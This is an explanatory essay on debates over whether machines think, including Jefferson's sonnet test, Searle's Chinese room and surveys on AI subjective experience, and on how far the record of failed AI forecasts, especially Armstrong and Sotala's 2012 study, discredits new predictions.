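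Whether a claim about 1957 was true depends on what "think" means, and later events cannot change the answer. Simon later defined an act as intelligent if people would call it intelligent when a human did it, a definition The New Atlantis takes from a 1996 paper by the computer scientist Raj Reddy. Simon said he knew that a friend was intelligent because the friend played fairly good chess, and he applied the same rule to computers. He concluded, "Let's stop using the future tense when talking about computer intelligence."

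Simon was right in 1957 by that definition, since people need intelligence to find proofs in logic and the Logic Theorist had found some. The New Atlantis objects that the definition covers any tool that does a moderately complicated job. A pocket calculator would qualify, because people admire anyone who can multiply large numbers in their head. The definition also ignores how the machine gets its result, which is odd given that Simon valued the Logic Theorist as a theory of human thought because it seemed to go through steps similar to a person's.

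### Jefferson's sonnet

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who later debated with Turing on the BBC, had already set a much stricter condition in a lecture, *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949). He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves failed; it could only signal them.

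Machines can now write poems. In 2024 two researchers at the University of Pittsburgh reported that ordinary readers trying to tell ChatGPT's poems from those of Shakespeare and nine other poets were right 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than they would have been by guessing. This would not have satisfied Jefferson, because his condition was about why the machine wrote the poem.

Turing replied that this condition, taken strictly, rules out every kind of evidence, because the only way to be certain that a machine feels is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, so the argument leads to solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. People avoid endless argument about this by a "polite convention that everyone thinks", which Turing wanted to extend to machines if they could converse well enough.

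Turing illustrated the point with an imagined oral examination, in which a machine defends a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Jefferson had called artificial signalling "an easy contrivance". Turing thought this description fitted a machine that played a recording of a sonnet, but doubted that Jefferson would apply it to one that could answer like this.

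Turing also predicted, though this has attracted less attention, that most supporters of Jefferson's argument could be persuaded to abandon it rather than accept solipsism. Language models can now discuss a sonnet at this level for hours, but many people still deny that the models feel anything, without doubting that their neighbours do.

Turing offered his critics too narrow a choice, because people have evidence about their neighbours besides conversation. According to The New Atlantis, we assume on sight that any human being can think, and use conversation only to judge how well. Our neighbours also have the same kind of brain as we do, which is a better reason than appearance to believe they think.

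### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made the brain central to his case against thinking programs. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. Searle did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind. He cited Newell and Simon's 1963 statement that computers had exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings.

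Searle's main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, because its makers had given it general knowledge about restaurants.

Searle then imagined doing the program's job in Chinese, a language he did not know:

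1. He sits in a locked room and receives three batches of Chinese writing. Unknown to him, they are background knowledge, a story, and questions about the story.
2. Rules in English tell him which characters to hand back. He can follow them by recognising the characters' shapes, without knowing what any character means.
3. He becomes so quick, and the rules are so good, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

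In his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle does everything that a computer running a Chinese-language program would do, yet he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted the brain as a machine. But he held that a thinking machine must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and that a program alone cannot supply them.

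Many AI researchers answered with what Searle called the systems reply. They argued that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside the man, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This response assumes that a man must understand whatever any system inside him understands, which defenders of the reply deny. Searle's better point is that their only evidence for this second understanding is the good answers, and he disputes that good answers are sufficient evidence.

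The argument also relies on an intuition about a man following a manageable set of rules. At one operation a second, a man doing LLaMa-3.1-405B's calculations by hand would take about 25,000 years to produce a single fragment of a word. This does not refute Searle, whose conclusion covers any program at any speed, but it is a reason to be less confident about what such a system would or wouldn't understand.

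In his Chinese room argument, Searle does not predict how machines will behave. He assumes from the start that the answers are perfect, so whether real machines succeed or fail at conversation is not evidence for or against his argument.

### Extracting a forecast from the argument

Armstrong and Sotala nevertheless drew from it their forecast about AI based on modified human brains. Armstrong and colleagues later drew three predictions from Searle's paper:

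- philosophers' progress in explaining the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people to design better AI;
- symbolic AI will not succeed, because its supporters wrongly credit simple programs with understanding;
- a team that builds an AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than an otherwise equal team that copies what the mind does.

A 2014 assessment judged the predictions about philosophy and symbolic AI correct because the field had moved away from symbolic AI. It left the prediction about brain-like components undecided because it was too early to judge.

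The predictions overestimated how much progress would depend on philosophy. Engineers replaced hand-written rules with neural networks trained on data, without first working out how symbols acquire meaning. The prediction that symbolic AI would fail has held up better. But Searle's argument gave no reason to expect neural networks to succeed where explicit rules had failed, because it applies equally to a neural network on a computer.

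Language models running on ordinary chips have passed versions of the Turing test, and no project that uses living brain cells has come close, but the comparison is unequal because companies have spent far more on the chips. The prediction's wording is also ambiguous, since someone who counts an artificial neural network as "brain-like" could claim that it came true.

The more basic objection is that these forecasts change the argument. To derive the forecast about brain-like components, Armstrong and colleagues add the premise that understanding is harder to simulate without having it. Searle's paper does not need this premise, and in his example a man who understands nothing gives perfect answers, which makes the premise irrelevant. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast comes from the intuitions behind Searle's article, not from the article itself. If the forecast fails,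 a follower of Searle can give up the extra premise and keep everything Searle argued. The test would show how hard understanding is to imitate, but not whether programs understand.

### What the public and researchers believe

In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that a language model had developed subjective experience, which others quickly dismissed. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, measured how common such beliefs were. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 adults chosen to represent the US population. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The table gives the median answers.

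| Question about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that it will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that it will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which it has an even chance of existing | 2050 | 2050 |
| Chance that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |
| Chance that people could tell, if it did exist | 60% | 60% |

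Respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. The researchers' average for 2024 was 12%, far above the median of 1%, because a minority gave high figures. For the even-chance dates, respondents had to name a year and could not answer "never", which may have made those dates too early.

Most of the public believed that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write a complex book, but no ability on the list seemed to most researchers to require it. A researcher who thinks such work doesn't require experience can't use a machine's success at it as evidence that the machine has experience.

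Other surveys of the public asked different questions and seem to show much stronger belief. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites one in which about 20% of American adults said that sentient AI already existed. It also cites a 2024 paper by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, who found that most Americans thought it at least possible that language models have experiences. Their 300 participants rated ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 100, and 67% chose a number above 1. That 67% includes anyone who chose 2, so the result is compatible with the median of 5% that Dreksler and colleagues found.

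People can also believe that machines understand or have experience without wanting to give them legal standing. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reports that in June, 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be treated as a tool. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, though 21% of those under 30 did.

Specialists in the subject give forecasts close to those of AI researchers in general. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 67 experts gave a median estimate of 20% that a computer system capable of subjective experience would exist by 2030, and 65% that one would exist by 2100. The participants included David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of consciousness, and several others who study the possible minds of machines. The experts' figure for 2100 is slightly lower than the 70% from AI researchers, although one would expect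 self-selection to raise it, since people who find the idea absurd seldom choose such work.

### Claims that machines meet Turing's standard

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, including Turing's own. They relied partly on Jones and Bergen's three-player experiment. Their claim about intelligence can be true even if the models experience nothing.

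Bergen himself doubts that the experiment measured the sort of intelligence Turing had in mind. Harnad's standard would also rule out success in a single evening, because he requires the likeness to last a lifetime. He says openly that he is following the implications of Turing's paper, whatever Turing intended. Turing did not set that requirement, and by the published rules the machines have done what he asked.

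The published rules are less clearly a standard for *thinking*. Turing replaced the question about thinking with one about the game, and argued that anyone satisfied by an oral examination should be satisfied by the game as well. He did not simply assert, as The New Atlantis complains, that a machine that convinces enough observers must be thinking. Harnad is right that Turing did not prove that a machine which passes must be thinking. A machine that plays well has earned the polite convention of assuming that others think, but people can still decline to apply it.

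### What could settle the question

Observing a machine's behaviour can settle forecasts about the imitation game, or about Harnad's fuller test, which includes physical abilities. But Harnad accepts that no empirical test, however demanding, can show whether a machine has a mind. Better performance will therefore never satisfy Jefferson's condition, which requires the machine to actually feel.

Public usage can settle Turing's forecast about opinion if someone sets the criterion in advance. A pollster could show educated adults the sentence "This machine is thinking" and ask whether it is literally true, a figure of speech or false. If 95% in several countries said it was literally true, the forecast would clearly have come true. None of the surveys described here included this question. Advertising could also produce such a result among the public without any change in the machines.

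An accepted theory of consciousness could settle whether forecasts of machine experience were right, but the leading theories disagree about computers. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious when it makes information widely available to its specialised parts, and a program could in principle be organised that way. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of causes and effects, so a conventional chip would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran. Supporters of the two theories helped design an experiment on 256 people, published in 2025, and its results conflicted with important predictions of both.

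Without such a theory, nobody will be able to score the forecasts for 2034 when the year arrives. The respondents in the Dreksler survey half expected this. A researcher who gave both median answers, 70% for machine experience by 2100 and 60% for being able to recognise it, put the chance that both would hold at

0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

People may have to decide how to treat such machines before anyone can tell whether the forecasts were right. The median researcher in that survey would give a machine some moral consideration once they were 65% confident that it had experience, and the median member of the public would do so at 67%.

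## Does a record of failed predictions discredit new ones?

Apart from results that came from a misread spreadsheet, Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study of AI predictions is better evidence that the date of human-level AI is uncertain than that it is distant. The study seemed to give statistical support to a common argument that forecasters, including Simon, Good and Minsky, have been wrong since the 1950s, so anyone who says that human-level AI is near is presumably wrong too.

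### The 2012 study

The Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had two researchers search the literature for predictions made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. To compare these, Armstrong reduced each to a single year:

- if the forecaster gave a range, he took the middle, rounded down;
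- if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year;
- if the source collected several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date;
- if the forecaster dated only a weaker machine or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

By these rules, Good's 1959 range of 1972 to 1989 becomes 1980. Phrases such as "within thirty years" might mean a range or a final date, so Armstrong decided case by case. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be assigned dates 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

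Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasts of machine intelligence were often fifty years apart, and that seven were for dates after 2100. If two forecasts are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, no matter when machine intelligence arrives.

The study also tested two popular theories about forecasters. One is that they expect AI near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the theory were right, older forecasters would also expect a shorter wait, but AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait.

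One theory is that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing, and that recent forecasts might well contain the same errors as the failed ones.

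Forecasters who keep saying "twenty years" are not necessarily ignoring the evidence, however. Suppose someone believes that AI depends on a lucky discovery, with a 3.4% chance of success each year. The chance of success within twenty years is then

1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%.

This person could reasonably have said "about twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010. Someone who expects steady progress towards a known goal can't justify repeating that estimate, because each year should bring the goal a year closer.

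### Experts without feedback

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that expert judgement tends to be good when the task is repetitive, when the problem can be divided into parts, and above all when experts quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster gets this feedback every day, but someone who predicted in 1965 that human-level AI would exist by 1985 had to wait twenty years for it. The only feature of AI forecasting that clearly favoured the experts was that people expect some errors.

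Forecasters can get more feedback by predicting intermediate steps, as people now do in contests to forecast benchmark scores. But practice at predicting next year's scores may not help much in predicting the date of something decades away.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning hard work and money, from "insight", meaning unexpected new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well. Video-game companies, for example, seldom miss their release dates by a very large margin, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought would probably not be solved soon, given how long it had gone unsolved. Mathematicians at least know exactly what they have to prove, whereas AI researchers don't know which insights they lack.

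Forecasts based on computing power assume that steady work will be enough to produce AI. Armstrong and Sotala would accept such a forecast only if the forecaster had shown that no new insights were needed, and they found that many forecasters had not shown this.

### The misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the comparison between experts and non-experts was invalid because the published data did not record who was an expert (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date. It listed 62 forecasts as based on "expert authority", which could mean an expert's unexplained intuition or an outsider's reliance on experts.

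An expert who used a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert.

In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but defended the wider conclusion that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive. He pointed out that experts still disagreed widely, that many of their forecasts had failed, and that psychological research still gave reasons to expect them to do badly. The preference for dates about twenty years away also remains, at least in the collection as a whole. Of the 95 forecasts by experts and non-experts, 34 (36%) were for such dates, and that total is the same no matter who is classed as an expert.

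AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not about general AI from the collection, and added some forecasts that the original search had missed. The edited collection has 65 forecasts. AI Impacts also sorted the forecasters by field, separating researchers who worked on AGI itself from those who worked on other parts of AI. The table combines the percentages that Armstrong calculated for Grace's correction with the median dates from AI Impacts.

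| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small, with only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others in the last column. Still, the gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers appears throughout the range. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts it at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years between the least optimistic.

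AGI researchers may expect AI sooner than outsiders do because they know more about it. But people who already believe that AGI is achievable soon are also more likely to go into the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this makes experts' forecasts too early, perhaps by decades, but notes that the data can't rule out better knowledge as the explanation. The difference between experts' and outsiders' forecasts therefore doesn't show which group to believe.

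### Four premises

The argument that new forecasts will fail because old ones did depends on four premises:

1. The new forecasts are of the same kind as the old ones.
2. The new forecasters have no better evidence.
3. The old forecasts that people cite are a fair sample of those that forecasters made.
4. The forecasts whose dates have passed show how accurate the others will be.

Old and new predictions are only partly comparable. Many old forecasters said that a machine would definitely exist by some date, while many recent ones give probabilities. Minsky's forecast for the 1990s failed, but Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, so its absence by then would not by itself prove him wrong. Citing Simon and Newell's chess prediction against a forecast of AGI also compares a single milestone with a much broader claim.

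AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that forecasters before and after 2000 expected to wait about equally long for machine intelligence. But most of the forecasts in the two groups were made within twenty years of each other, so they are weak evidence about how expectations changed over the whole period.

The six forecasts from before 1980 were unusual. All of them predicted human-level AI in less than 30 years, the median wait in the collection. If each had an even chance of being below the median, the chance that all six would be is

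(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%.

AI Impacts concludes that early forecasters were more optimistic than recent ones. If so, past failures would be weaker evidence against new predictions, because recent forecasters would not share the error that made the early dates wrong. But the calculation treats the six forecasts as independent, even though several of the early forecasters knew each other's work. Michie's 1972 survey, which covered about ten times as many people, also suggests that the optimists were not typical even then.

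The second premise is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2012. Simon and Minsky were extrapolating from programs that proved short theorems or played checkers. Forecasters now have programs that converse on almost any subject and that reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The new forecasts could still be wrong. The early forecasters also thought they had impressive evidence, and Dreyfus's objection still applies, since success at some tasks does not show that the same methods will work on the remaining ones, such as most physical work. But someone who claims that nothing has changed has to explain why the recent achievements don't matter.

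### Who made the forecasts

The premise about a fair sample fails most clearly. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the edited collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people interviewed in 2011 and 2012 by Alexander Kruel, a writer interested in the future of technology. The printed counts are 5, 18 and 23 for these groups and 29 for everyone else, which add up to 75 instead of 65. The 29 should probably be 19, which would correct the total and give the three groups 46 of the 65 forecasts, or 71%.

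The searchers had tended to find people close to them. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser found several forecasts that the collection had missed, and suspected that searchers with different contacts, such as people in machine learning, would have found a different set. He therefore advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the dates.

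Even a perfect search of published forecasts would favour early dates, for several reasons given in AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. People who expect AI in ten years are more worried or excited than people who expect it in a hundred, so they write about it more. Publishers also prefer surprising claims. Finally, suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may not, so someone collecting forecasts could miss the later dates.

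Collectors can also introduce this bias. The original collection counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction, but not Kapor's. AI Impacts used a comparison with surveys to estimate roughly that these publication biases make the median public forecast less than ten years too early. That bias is too small to explain the failures of the 1960s, but the forecasts people quote today are also skewed because writers choose famous mistakes. Some of the quotations are also exaggerated or doubtful.

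The least quotable forecasts in the collection may be among the best. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that 20 interviewees estimated when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Nothing that happened by late 2026 is strong evidence against those dates.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

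The last premise, that failed forecasts show how accurate the others will be, does not account for a selection effect. Suppose 30 people predict in 1980 when human-level AI will arrive, and different groups of 30 do the same in 1990 and 2000. In each group, ten people say it will take 10 years, ten say 20 and ten say 30. At the end of 2010, human-level AI still does not exist.

| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
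|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 failed |
| 1990 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 still open |
| 2000 | 10 failed | 10 still open | 10 still open |
| Total failed | 30 (50%) | 20 (33%) | 10 (17%) |

In this example, half of the failed forecasts were for 10 years ahead, compared with a third of all forecasts, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. Short forecasts come due sooner, so failed forecasts should have shorter time horizons on average than the full collection.

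In Armstrong and Sotala's data, the failed forecasts looked much like all the others. In the example, that would happen only if newer forecasters behaved differently from older ones. If 90 more people made forecasts at the end of 2010, with 60 saying 10 years, 30 saying 20 and nobody saying 30, the whole collection would have the same proportions as the failures. The resemblance therefore suggests that forecasting habits had changed, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. The evidence is weak, because they had only 15 failures and AI Impacts found no clear change when it directly compared forecasts from before and after 2000.

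The same example shows a more basic problem. Until the machine is built, every forecast that has come due must have been too early, and no forecast can be shown to be too late. At the end of 2010, the record consists of 60 failures and no successes. If someone builds the machine in 2011, the 30 open forecasts, for 2020 and 2030, all turn out to be too late, but nobody could have known this from the record a year earlier.

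People would see a perfect record of failure whether human-level AI were one year away or a century away. The record can show that particular forecasters were too optimistic, but not which of these two situations we are in.

### Writers who think the optimists were right

Some recent writers draw the opposite lesson from the record. In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. He was dismayed that so many people there were worried about AI, and said so in a Vox article. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

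Matthews says two rules of thumb misled him. He had assumed that if AI were going to be so important, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He had also distrusted any argument that needed several imaginative steps. He now gives more weight to the people who expected AI to transform society, and cites some of their recent forecasts. One is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews says it is on course for $650–700 billion.

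These examples justify taking the group seriously, but they are not a fair sample either. Matthews remembers the people he met in 2015 partly because several became prominent when AI succeeded. One of them, Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews also works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported research on AI risk. He does mention a counterexample, the Extropians, futurists with a poor forecasting record. Many of Muehlhauser's 1990s futurists belonged to their mailing list, so part of the same community supplies evidence for both sides.

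Matthews mainly credits the people at the conference with being open to the possibility that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. Being right about that is easier than predicting a date. The more precise successes he cites were forecasts for one or two years ahead, and they do not show that the same people can predict when human-level AI will arrive. He remains extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses them.

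Some people still cite failed forecasts, including recent ones, as a reason to doubt new ones. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the software industry. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He was talking about how well machines would perform, and he added that it might take ten years, but critics sometimes retell this as a prediction that radiologists' jobs would disappear by 2021.

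Both cases are good reasons to be wary of confident dates from leading figures in AI. But in a list of failures, a forecast that was a year early counts the same as one that was fifty years early. For someone deciding how to prepare, the size of the error matters more than the number of failures.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Armstrong and Sotala recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any forecast of when AI will arrive. They did not conclude that it was far away, and Armstrong himself predicted that it would probably arrive in the next five to 80 years.

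Greater uncertainty makes both earlier and later dates more likely. Suppose an expert predicts human-level AI in 2040, give or take five years. Someone who knows how badly such experts disagree might widen the range to twenty years either side. That person should take both 2030 and 2055 more seriously than the expert does. Moving the date only later would require evidence that the expert tends to predict dates that are too early. The optimism of people who enter the field is some evidence of this bias, but researchers' recent underestimates of progress in language and mathematics suggest the opposite bias.

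The long wait itself is also some evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, the formula that analysts used as a benchmark for Metaculus forecasters, gives a rough idea of how much. There were 70 years from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting, to 2025. If nobody built human-level AI in any of them, the chance of success in the next year is

(0 + 1) ÷ (70 + 2) ≈ 1.4%,

and applying the rule year after year gives an even chance within 71 years, or by about 2096. This is later than most recent forecasts. But the calculation uses only the number of years without success, so the answer would be the same if Simon, Good and Minsky had never predicted anything. It also ignores everything researchers have learned since 1956, and would give the same date if computers still could not play chess.
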